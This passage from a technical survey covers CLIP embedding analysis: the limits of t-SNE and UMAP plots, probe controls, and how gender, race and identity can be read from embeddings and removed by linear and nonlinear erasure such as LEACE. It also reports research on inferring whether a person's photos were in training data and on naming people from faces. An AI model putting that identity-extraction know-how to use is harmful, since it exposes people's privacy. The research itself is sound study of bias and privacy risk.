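For any dataset divided into groups, and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is provably a second dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times as large but whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same at every perplexity. A plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to zero.

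The proof adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the plot do not change. As $C$ grows, the distances become nearly equal in relative terms, and the silhouette score falls towards zero.

In a small example, three photographs of women lie at 1, 2 and 3 on one coordinate, and three of men lie at 7, 8 and 9. Each photograph also has something unique to it, such as its background, which moves it a distance of $\sqrt{50}$ along its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This adds 100 to every squared distance between photographs. The distance between the first two women rises from 1 to 10.05, and the distance between the closest woman and man rises from 4 to 10.77. Photographs in the same group are now almost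 as far apart as photographs in different groups, but t-SNE produces the same plot as before.

A linear classifier can still separate the women and men perfectly using the first coordinate. The grouping is real, but t-SNE exaggerates the distance between the groups here. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring an added constant may help filter out noise.

The exact result may need up to $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ images, so a plot of 2,000 faces could need 1,999, far more than CLIP has. Approximate versions need fewer. In an experiment that sampled two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the number of dimensions increased, but the plot hardly changed.

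Nearly identical data can also produce very different t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this by taking 200 equidistant points and changing the distances between them by at most about 1%. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result shows what is possible when distances are nearly equal. Real embeddings may be more stable.

### Outliers and a single added point

A t-SNE plot also cannot show how unusual an image is. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a plot of many points, no point can be separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are narrower than one unit). This is because the neighbour probabilities from each image must sum to 1 even if all its neighbours are remote, which pulls the point towards them. In practice the separation was rarely above 0.2 times the width. On financial data with 50 fraudulent cases among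 5,050, PCA kept most of the fraudulent cases apart from the others, while t-SNE mixed them together.

Adding one point can have a much larger effect. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE drew as two clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, two sampled points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the average, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. The PCA plot barely changed. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to one added point, but adding several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

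A real photograph is unlikely to cause this in CLIP, because almost no image embeddings lie near their average. The experiment is more useful for showing that t-SNE depends on which points are nearest neighbours, even when many others are almost as near.

### Clusters that t-SNE hides

t-SNE can fail to show clusters that exist, which matters when an unlearning paper presents a plot without clusters as evidence that a concept is gone. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021), Yang, Chen and Corander gave five examples, including space shuttle measurements and radar profiles of forests. In each, they could sort the table of similarities between data points into clear blocks, with most of the high values inside groups, but the t-SNE plot showed a ball, a tangle or many small fragments, with no major clusters.

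On the three smallest datasets, the clusters remained hidden at every perplexity tried, from 10 to 150. Two other optimisation algorithms usually reduced the mismatch between $P$ and $Q$ further, but the plots were no clearer. A different plotting method did show the clusters, although its layouts had a larger mismatch by t-SNE's own measure. The problem is therefore the quantity t-SNE minimises, and running it for longer would not help.

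Mathematicians had already proved that t-SNE shows clusters that are round and far enough apart, but none of the datasets that Yang, Chen and Corander checked met the conditions of these proofs. The embeddings of 80 people may not meet them either.

### Why "before" and "after" plots do not match up

If separate t-SNE plots are fitted to the original and altered embeddings, a cluster that appears on the left in one plot and on the right in the other may not have moved at all in CLIP's space. Rotating or mirroring a plot preserves the distances between its points, so the plot fits the embeddings equally well. The points' starting positions also affect which of many local optima t-SNE stops at, so the clusters can end up in different arrangements.

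A t-SNE plot can also hide real changes. Bergam and colleagues proved that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. If an unlearning method shrank all the distances between image embeddings to a tenth, the plots from before and after unlearning could look identical.

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) measured how much UMAP plots vary when the data stays the same, using up to 1,000 runs at the default settings on each of 31 datasets. The plots were compared after Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and resizes one plot to fit another as closely as possible. The remaining differences were small for some datasets and large for others. On a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

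Patterns that appear in every run can also be misleading. The same study plotted a single bell-shaped cloud, which has no clusters, and the runs were almost identical, all showing denser and sparser patches that came from noise. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run, then taking each point's median position across runs, reduced this problem.

PCA allows a fairer comparison if the researcher computes the two directions from the original embeddings and uses them for both plots. The positions are then comparable, but the plots show only changes along those two directions. If a projection removes gender along some other direction, the points will not appear to move.

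### Checks in the original space

De Bodt and colleagues recommend using plots to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses on the full data. Three measures for such tests don't require training a classifier.

The simplest is neighbour agreement, the average share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that have its label:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest images with the label of } i}{k}$$

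For embeddings of length one, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same nearest neighbours. If $n$ images are divided into equal groups of $m$, the share of an image's neighbours expected to have the same label by chance is $(m-1)/(n-1)$. For 1,600 photographs, this is about 50% if the labels are two genders with 800 photographs each, but 1.2% if they are 80 people with 20 photographs each. Agreement of 50% would therefore be very strong evidence that the embeddings group photographs by person, but no evidence that they group them by gender.

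The silhouette score is the second measure. The third compares the variance between groups with the variance within them. With $G$ groups of sizes $n_g$, group averages $\mu_g$ and overall average $\mu$, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g n_g\|\mu_g-\mu\|^2}{\frac{1}{n-G}\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}\|x_i-\mu_g\|^2}$$

It is about 1 when the labels have nothing to do with the embeddings. For the three women at 1, 2 and 3 and the three men at 7, 8 and 9, the group averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5. The numerator is $3\cdot 9+3\cdot 9=54$ and the denominator is $4/4=1$, so $R=54$. The private directions change two of the three measures a great deal:

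| | One coordinate only | With private directions |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement ($k=2$, chance 40%) | 100% | 100% |
| Silhouette score | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Variance ratio $R$ | 54 | 2.04 |
| Highest $R$ for any other split into threes | 1.61 | 1.10 |

The groups are perfectly separable even though their silhouette score is only 0.14. In CLIP's several hundred dimensions, unrelated variation often lowers the score in this way. A low score or chance-level neighbour agreement is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent, because a linear probe can pick out a single direction that has little effect on the distances.

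The last row of the table compares the real labels with shuffled ones. There are ten ways to split six photographs into two groups of three, and the real split has the highest ratio in both columns. But an arbitrary split would rank first one time in ten, so six photographs are too few to rule out chance. With more images, a researcher can shuffle the labels a thousand times and count how often the shuffled score equals or exceeds the real one. Running the same test before and after a removal gives each version of the embeddings its own baseline.

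For gender, the researcher should shuffle labels between people, so that all photographs of one person still share a label. If CLIP grouped photographs by person and not by gender, and there were 20 photographs of each person, the ten nearest neighbours of any photograph would show the same person and therefore the same gender, giving 100% agreement. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would lower agreement to about 50%, and the drop would wrongly suggest a gender region. Shuffling between people would leave agreement at 100%, correctly showing that it reflects only identity.

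## Trained classifiers: how well gender and identity can be read from embeddings

Instead of comparing distances between embeddings, a linear probe looks for the one direction that best separates the labelled groups. For an embedding $x$, a gender probe computes

$$P(\text{woman}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ give the direction, and the offset $b$ sets the boundary's position along it. Training fits both to the labels. Zero-shot classification has the same form, except that $w$ comes from the difference between two prompt embeddings and $b$ is zero.

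### Controls for a probe

When there are few training photographs, a probe's high accuracy on them doesn't show that the embeddings encode the attribute. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 513 points into two groups however they are labelled, even at random. The probe must therefore be tested on new photographs, and for gender these should show people who are not in the training set.

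Suppose a dataset has 20 photographs each of 80 people, and CLIP places each person's photographs in a tight cluster. The clusters then behave like 80 points, and a probe can learn any division of them. If a researcher assigned the 80 people to two groups by coin toss and trained the probe on 15 photographs of each person, it would classify the other five correctly. On new people, its accuracy would drop to 50%. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes a related check, the control task, which compares the probe with one trained on arbitrary labels.

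The groups should also be balanced. If 80% of the photographs show women, a classifier that always answers "woman" is right 80% of the time. Correlated attributes need balancing too. In CelebA, young faces are labeled "female" more often than old ones, so a probe that detected only age could answer "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones. It would be correct for about 68% of the young faces and 60% of the old ones.

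The last control is an encoder with random weights. Its output still depends on the picture, so a probe might exploit crude cues such as a large dark area around the face. Only the accuracy above this baseline reflects CLIP's training.

### Information that a model may not use

A probe that passes all these controls shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a probe can pick up information left over from earlier processing that later steps ignore.

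*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise suggests that many of the features a probe relies on do not drive the model's behaviour.

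No layers follow CLIP's final embedding, so whether the gender information in it affects a classification depends on the prompts. Gender affects the choice between "nurse" and "doctor" if the difference between those two prompt embeddings has a component along the gender direction. Testing whether CLIP uses gender requires an intervention. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) reports the effect of removing four attention heads (small components of the encoder) linked to gender, then classifying 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations. The association between gender and predicted occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average. The encoder seems to use gender through these gender-linked heads, but 95% of the association remained without them.

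### One direction or several

A probe's high accuracy does not show that gender occupies a single direction. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a gender probe on FairFace embeddings from ViT-B/32 and reached 94.7% accuracy. They then deleted the direction the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The new probes reached 92.9% after one deletion, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten.

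There may be fewer gender directions than the roughly ten this seems to imply. Suppose the averages of women and men differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, and the variance within each group is 1 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second. The best probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so its direction is (4, 1), whereas the averages differ along (1, 1). Deleting (4, 1) leaves the averages 0.73 apart, so the next probe can still detect gender. Deleting (1, 1) would make the averages equal in one step.

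*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports the same pattern in word embeddings. A single deletion along the difference between the averages achieved what took many rounds of repeated probing, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). A small neural network could still recover the gender of most words, with 81.6% accuracy after the single deletion and 85.0% after 35 rounds of probing.

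Zhao and colleagues also listed the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting each attribute. Gender shared 37 of its coordinates with race and 31 with age, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This overlap is a good reason not to edit individual coordinates. Another is that replacing all 100 gender coordinates with neutral values lowered the probe's accuracy only to 94.0%. The overlap is not evidence against the attributes having separate directions, because orthogonal directions can share every coordinate, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

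### Gender, race and age in the original CLIP tests

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on FairFace, both with a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's embeddings and with prompts alone. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| | Fitted classifier | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, White faces | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Gender, all other faces | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| Race, White faces | 93.4 | 58.3 |
| Race, all other faces | 92.8 | 91.3 |
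| Age, White faces | 63.8 | 57.1 |
| Age, all other faces | 63.1 | 54.3 |

Gender accuracy varied little between racial groups. The fitted classifier ranged from 96.5% on White faces to 98.4% on Middle Eastern faces, and its widest gap between men and women was among Latino faces (96.5% for men, 99.2% for women). A similar classifier fitted to a network trained to predict Instagram hashtags reached about 94%, so much of this accuracy is not specific to CLIP.

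The race result for White faces is the most informative, because a classifier trained on the embeddings is 35 percentage points more accurate than prompting. The gap may exist because captions rarely mention that a person is white, which would leave the text encoder with little to learn from.

Prompts can fail because they define a poor direction in the embedding space or because they put the boundary in the wrong place along a good one. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures, using 11,299 photographs with no album split between the training and test sets. With ViT-L/14 and whole faces, prompts reached 95.5% accuracy and a linear classifier on the image embeddings reached 95.8%. With only the eye regions, prompts fell to 75.6% because they labelled 45% of the women as men.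 Moving the boundary along the same prompt direction raised accuracy to 85.3%, close to the 85.9% of a linear classifier that could use any direction. The prompts therefore gave a good direction but a badly placed boundary, as would be expected if all the eye images shared a vector that pushed their scores towards "man".

Radford and colleagues also tested how often CLIP assigns harmful labels to photographs of people. They gave it 10,000 FairFace photographs and added labels such as "criminal", "thief" and "gorilla" to the usual ones for race and gender. CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. It assigned non-human labels to 4.9% of all the photographs and to about 14% of the photographs of Black people.

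These rates depend heavily on which labels are available. The share of children aged 3 to 9 who were given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3% when the researchers added the label "child". The image embeddings were the same in both runs, so a zero-shot result reflects the list of prompts as much as the embeddings.

CLIP identified the gender of members of the US Congress from photographs with 100% accuracy. Lowering the probability threshold for labels to 0.5% added "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

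### How much the training captions explain

The source of such associations is easier to study in models whose training data is public, such as those trained on LAION-400M. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label the people in the whole dataset, though they could download only 91% of it. A detector drew 277 million boxes around people, about 200 million of which were large enough to use.

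Girrbach and colleagues labelled gender by first having three vision-language models sort a sample of three million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They chose 100,000 boxes on which the models mostly agreed, trained a classifier on 80% of them, and ran it on the full set. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on boxes held back for testing. Two people then checked 648 images and found no case in which it had confused a man with a woman, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when they judged the person's gender unclear. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women.

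The next step was to compare the data with the models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues took the captions containing the word whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer the word's text embedding $c$ was to images of women than to images of men. Since all embeddings have length one, this difference in average cosine is

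$$\bar{x}_F\cdot c-\bar{x}_M\cdot c=(\bar{x}_F-\bar{x}_M)\cdot c$$

where $\bar{x}_F$ and $\bar{x}_M$ are the average image embeddings of women and men. It measures how far the word lies along the gender direction of the images.

For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a linear fit on the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this measure, depending on which photographs represented women and men. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. A word that appears mostly in captions for pictures of men therefore tends to lie on the male side, so the gender direction is unlikely to be orthogonal to the directions for occupations.

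This is a correlation. Proving that the captions cause the associations would require retraining CLIP on rebalanced data, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do. They suggest that some of the unexplained part comes from indirect links, where two words often appear together and only one of them appears with a gender. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with pictures of non-white people.

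### Putting names to faces

Radford and colleagues tested how well CLIP could identify people by using it to match CelebA photographs with celebrities' names. ViT-L/14 matched 59.2% of the photographs correctly when there were 100 possible names, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Gender and race alone could not produce these figures. If there were seven equally common race groups, gender and race would narrow 1,000 names to about 70, and a guess among those would be right about 1.4% of the time.

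Hintersdorf and colleagues designed their identity inference test to let people check whether a model had trained on their pictures, using only the model's outputs. The test relies on the fact that CLIP can only learn a name from its training data. For LAION-400M, they ran it on three CLIP models with 21 wordings of the prompt and 152 people, each of whom appeared in the data fewer than 300 times, if at all.

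For the controlled version, they trained 18 models on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 2.8 million image-text pairs in which general words such as "actor" replace people's names. They varied the number of captioned pictures added for each included person from 1 to 75.

Success depended strongly on the number of training pictures per person. The test identified more than 95% of people when the models were trained with 75 pictures of each, about two thirds with 10 pictures, and 24.9% with a single picture in the ViT-B/32 model. For ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, it identified about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times among the 400 million pairs. A few dozen captioned photographs can therefore be enough for CLIP to link a face to a name.

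*Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, a larger study by Webster and Furon, found the test less reliable. They applied it to about 8,000 people from VGGFace2, about 1,000 of whom served as the group absent from the training data. When they set the threshold so that 1% of the absent people were wrongly flagged as included, the original procedure identified 45% to 55% of the people who were included, depending on the model. They suspect that some false positives are people whose race differs from the one most of the candidate names suggest, since a model can then pick the right name without having trained on them.

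Webster and Furon also tried to name people from photographs alone, choosing from about a million names from Wikipedia. At a threshold where 99.5% of the names given were correct, they named about a third of the people with the most vulnerable model, but fewer than 1% with another model trained on the same data.

Naming people required the face, but features around it, such as hair, evidently helped. With a looser threshold (95% correct), the most exposed model named 45% of the people from ordinary head-and-shoulders crops and 26% from tight crops of the face. When Webster and Furon blurred the face and kept the surroundings, it named almost no one.

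All these tests depend on a link between the image and text encoders. Face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, uses only the image encoder. It may therefore work even for someone whose pictures have never been online and whose name CLIP could not have learned.

### Sparse dictionaries

A probe finds only the attribute that a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without labels, by describing each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

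$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is the direction of one concept, and $z_j$ is that concept's strength in the image or text. A small network computes the strengths from $x$ and sets all but the largest to zero. Training adjusts the network and the dictionary until the sum is close to the original embedding. Researchers then name the concepts by looking at the inputs that activate them most. A dictionary can contain thousands of directions in a 512-dimensional space, so they cannot all be orthogonal.

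Changing the strength of a single concept in an embedding can help show what a classifier relies on. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a gender classifier trained on CelebA embeddings with an F1 score of about 0.99 (1 means no errors). Strengthening the "bearded" concept moved the classifier's output towards male, "blonde" moved it towards female, and "glasses" moved it slightly towards male. The classifier's gender direction therefore overlaps with the directions for beards, blonde hair and glasses.

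Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, fitted sparse autoencoders to CLIP and three similar models and checked whether repeated training gave the same concepts. On SigLIP2, one of these models, five runs with 4,096 concepts each agreed poorly, with an average similarity of 0.16 between matched concepts. But the 512 most active concepts accounted for about 99% of the total activation strength, and their similarity was 0.92. The method is therefore dependable for common concepts such as "red" but not for rare ones. This is a problem for studying identity, since any one person is likely to be a rare concept.

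Most of the concepts were active almost only for images or almost only for texts, yet many of their directions were nearly orthogonal to those that separate images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step that keeps only the largest strengths. If images score slightly higher than texts on a concept, this step can keep the concept for images and drop it for texts. On their account, images and texts match through pairs of concepts, one for images and one for texts, that point in similar directions and tend to be active together.

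*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* disputes this account. The study trained its autoencoder with a small reward for activating the same concepts for an image and its caption. With this reward, the ratio of the image-caption match carried by shared concepts to that carried by single-modality concepts rose from 0.33 to 4.2 in ViT-B/32, with little loss in reconstruction quality. The reward favours this outcome, but it did not produce identical shared directions in artificial data that had none.

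Deleting the single-modality concepts closed the modality gap and barely affected how well images matched with captions in five of the six models tested. In the sixth, ViT-B/32, the measure of lost accuracy was 0.125, compared with at most 0.021 in the others. Its dictionary also left about 16% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained, so a concept missing from the dictionary could still be present in the embedding.

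### Different directions in images and texts

An image concept and a text concept can share a dictionary entry only if they share a direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by fitting one autoencoder to image embeddings and another to text embeddings. For each of 65 object categories with human labels, they found the direction in each autoencoder that best indicated the category and compared the two. The average cosine distance was 0.511, equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees. Imperfect fitting explains some of this distance, but it was larger than the distance between two autoencoders fitted to the same kind of input.

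Lee and colleagues proved that if a concept's image and text directions have a cosine of $\rho$, the best single dictionary entry for both loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared length in each modality, or about 26% at the average cosine they measured. They recommend fitting the image and text dictionaries separately and pairing the concepts afterwards. With ViT-B/32, this put the right caption first for 16.0% of images, compared with 4.7% for the method that rewards shared concepts. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead builds sparsity into CLIP's training and reports features that images and texts share.

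In CLIP models already in use, a direction taken from text may be at a large angle to the matching direction in images. Lee and colleagues measured this angle for objects such as those in street scenes and kitchens, and it may be smaller for gender. Even a large angle would be easy to overlook, because a direction can be good enough for classifying an attribute and still be a poor choice for removing it.

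Suppose the average embeddings for images of women and men are 0.4 apart, and individual embeddings scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. If the prompt direction has a cosine of 0.489 with the line between the averages, the averages are about 0.2 apart along that direction. A boundary halfway between them then labels 97.5% of the images correctly, about as well as CLIP's prompts do on real faces.

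Deleting the prompt direction from every image shrinks the distance between the averages by a factor of $\sqrt{1-0.489^2}\approx 0.87$, to about 0.35. The prompts can no longer be used to tell women from men, but a new probe trained on the altered embeddings would misclassify only 2 or 3 images in 10,000.

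## The mathematics of removing an attribute by linear projection

In the last example, deleting the prompt direction left gender readable because that direction differed from the direction of the line between the average embeddings of women and men. The line's direction is a better choice because it can be computed from the two averages alone, and deleting it prevents a newly trained linear probe from learning to predict gender.

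### Subtracting the difference between two averages

Let $\mu_W$ and $\mu_M$ be the average embeddings of women and men. Dividing their difference by its length gives a direction of length one:

$$v=\frac{\mu_W-\mu_M}{\|\mu_W-\mu_M\|}$$

Mean-difference projection replaces every embedding $x$ with

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

The number $x\cdot v$ is the image's position along $v$, so the subtraction moves every image to position zero in that direction without changing its position in any direction perpendicular to $v$.

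Suppose that in three dimensions the women's average is (5, 2, 3) and the men's is (3, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, so $v$ is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The women's average has position $(10+2+6)/3=6$ along $v$, and subtracting $6v=(4,2,4)$ leaves (1, 0, −1). The men's average has position $(6+1+2)/3=3$, and subtracting $3v=(2,1,2)$ also leaves (1, 0, −1). Individual embeddings can still end up elsewhere. For example, a woman's embedding at (6, 4, 1) moves to (2, 2, −3).

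For any two groups, if $v$ is the direction of the difference between their average embeddings, projecting out $v$ makes the averages equal. The projection is linear, so each group's average after projection is the projection of its original average. The difference between the original averages is a multiple of $v$, which the projection sends to zero.

The group averages in this example were nearly parallel before the projection, with a cosine of about 0.98, and the projection still made them equal. Erasure therefore does not require orthogonal group averages, and it can still work in CLIP, where a large shared vector normally makes the averages nearly parallel.

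If the gender difference is not at right angles to the age difference, deleting one shrinks the other. The relevant angle is between these differences in group averages, not between the averages themselves.

Deleting the direction of one group's average does not have the same effect. In the example, deleting the direction of (5, 2, 3) sends the women's average to the origin and the men's to about (0.37, −0.05, −0.58), which is 0.69 from the origin. If the two averages were orthogonal, they would still be separate after the deletion, because the men's average would not move.

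### When no linear predictor beats a constant guess

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages guarantee linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the label has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. If 60% of the images show women, the best constant guess under the usual logistic loss is a 60% probability of "woman" for every image. The condition must hold for every convex loss, meaning every loss for which the loss of the average of two predictions is no greater than the average of their losses.

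The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

- The embeddings are linearly guarded.
- All classes have the same average embedding.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the label.

For two groups, let $z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let $p$ be the share of women. The last two conditions are then equivalent because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=p(1-p)(\mu_W-\mu_M)$$

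Equal group averages give guardedness because of Jensen's inequality. If the loss is convex, replacing each embedding with the average of its group can't raise any linear predictor's expected loss. When the averages are equal, the predictor then has the same output for every embedding, so its original expected loss was no lower than that of a constant prediction.

For the converse, start with the best constant guess under logistic loss, which gives the embedding zero weight. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is $p(1-p)(\mu_M-\mu_W)$. If the averages differ, the gradient is not zero, and a small step downhill produces a linear predictor that beats the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires equal averages.

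Another equivalent condition is that every linear score has the same average in each group. An image's similarity to a CLIP prompt is a linear score, provided that the program does not rescale the altered embeddings. The difference between an image's "woman" and "man" similarities would then have the same average for women and men. That average need not be zero, so the prompts might still label almost everyone "woman".

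The theorem also covers more than two classes, where a projection must delete every direction in which the class averages differ. Removing gender requires deleting one direction, but removing identity could require deleting the whole space.

### Making the smallest change

Mean-difference projection already guarantees equal averages, but other projections do too, and some change the embeddings less. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes them least, which they call LEACE (least-squares concept erasure):

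$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all embeddings. The matrix $W$ whitens the embeddings, which means it rescales them to equal variance in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part of the whitened embedding that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original embedding.

For two groups, with $\delta=\mu_W-\mu_M$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings, the formula simplifies to

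$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Mean-difference projection and LEACE both move each image along the line between the averages, but by different distances. In mean-difference projection, the distance depends on the image's position along $\delta$. In LEACE, it depends on the image's position along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives more weight to the less noisy directions, as a good probe does.

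An example from Belrose and colleagues shows that LEACE can move points a smaller average squared distance than mean-difference projection does. Put two women at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and two men at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. Mean-difference projection sets that coordinate to zero, which gives an average squared distance of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which moves every point by 1 and gives an average squared distance of 1. The first coordinate carries no information about gender but predicts part of the second, so LEACE can use it to restore that part without restoring information about gender.

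LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that it moves points at a slant to the surface on which they land. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given surface, but guardedness determines only the direction to delete, so the surface still has to be chosen. LEACE uses the surface that minimises the average squared change, and the same surface is best however the different directions are weighted in measuring that change.

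Two older methods search for the directions by training classifiers. Iterative nullspace projection, the method in *Null It Out*, repeatedly trains a probe and removes the directions it uses, until new probes fail. Adversarial linear erasure (R-LACE) trains a projection against a classifier that tries to predict the concept from the projected embeddings. When Belrose and colleagues tested the methods on the language model BERT, R-LACE achieved almost perfect linear erasure of gender but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE. When they removed parts of speech, 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions and still left probe accuracy somewhat above the baseline, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions.

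In the gender test, which used BERT embeddings of short biographies, LEACE reduced linear probes for gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the altered embeddings, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. Linear guardedness for gender therefore does not guarantee equal treatment of women and men within each profession.

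### What equal averages leave open

Two groups can have the same average and still differ in spread. Suppose that in two dimensions the women lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the men on a circle of radius 3, both evenly spaced. Both averages are at the origin, so the points are linearly guarded and LEACE would not change them. But a classifier that answers "man" whenever

$$x_1^2+x_2^2>4$$

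makes no errors, and a small neural network could learn this rule. The groups can also have equal spread but different shapes, as in the earlier example with one group at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other at (0, 1) and (0, −1).

Even a linear score can remain informative, because guardedness concerns expected loss, not how a score ranks people. Suppose nine women in ten score +1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine men in ten score −1 and the tenth scores +9. Both averages are zero. Yet a cut-off at zero labels 90% of people correctly, and a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man 81% of the time. Logistic regression would still make the same prediction for everyone, because the large losses on the few extreme cases would outweigh any gain from using the score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) makes the same point about rankings in general.

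Rescaling embeddings to length one after the projection, as CLIP does, can undo the erasure. Suppose that after a projection the embeddings of women lie in equal numbers at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and those of men all lie at (1, 0). The two groups have the same average, and no straight line separates them. Rescaling moves the women's embeddings to about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) but leaves the men's at (1, 0). The averages are now about 0.29 apart, and a cut-off on the first coordinate separates the groups perfectly.

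Rescaling an image embedding does not change which prompt it matches best, because all the similarities are multiplied by the same number, but it can greatly affect a new probe. A researcher who needs embeddings of length one should therefore test them after rescaling.

The averages are exactly equal only for the images used to compute the projection. For new images, the direction is slightly wrong, and the error is larger when the embedding has more dimensions or the projection was computed from fewer images. A probe tested on the images used to fit LEACE will score at chance by construction, so that result doesn't show how well the projection works on new people.

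### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can find

To keep nonlinear classifiers from predicting an attribute, an erasure method must make the whole distribution of embeddings the same for both values of the attribute. The methods below attempt this for text embeddings, but none of the experiments used CLIP.

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps the simplicity of an orthogonal projection but deletes many more directions. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training finds the projection that makes the groups most alike. Its measure of likeness starts from a similarity between two embeddings,

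$$k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

and compares the average similarity within groups with that between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar{k}_{WW}+\bar{k}_{MM}-2\,\bar{k}_{WM}$$

This quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if the two distributions coincide. It would be positive for the two circles, even though their averages are equal. In practice, training did not fully equalise the averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by first applying an orthogonal version of LEACE.

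They tested this combination on BERT embeddings of biographies by training small neural networks to recover gender and profession. FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasure methods that use neural networks instead of a projection.

| | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
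| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Guessing | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Bringing gender accuracy close to chance lowered profession accuracy by at least 14 percentage points, compared with 2 points for linear erasure in the earlier BERT test. The final reduction in gender accuracy, from 55.9% to 54.1%, lowered profession accuracy by another 11 points.

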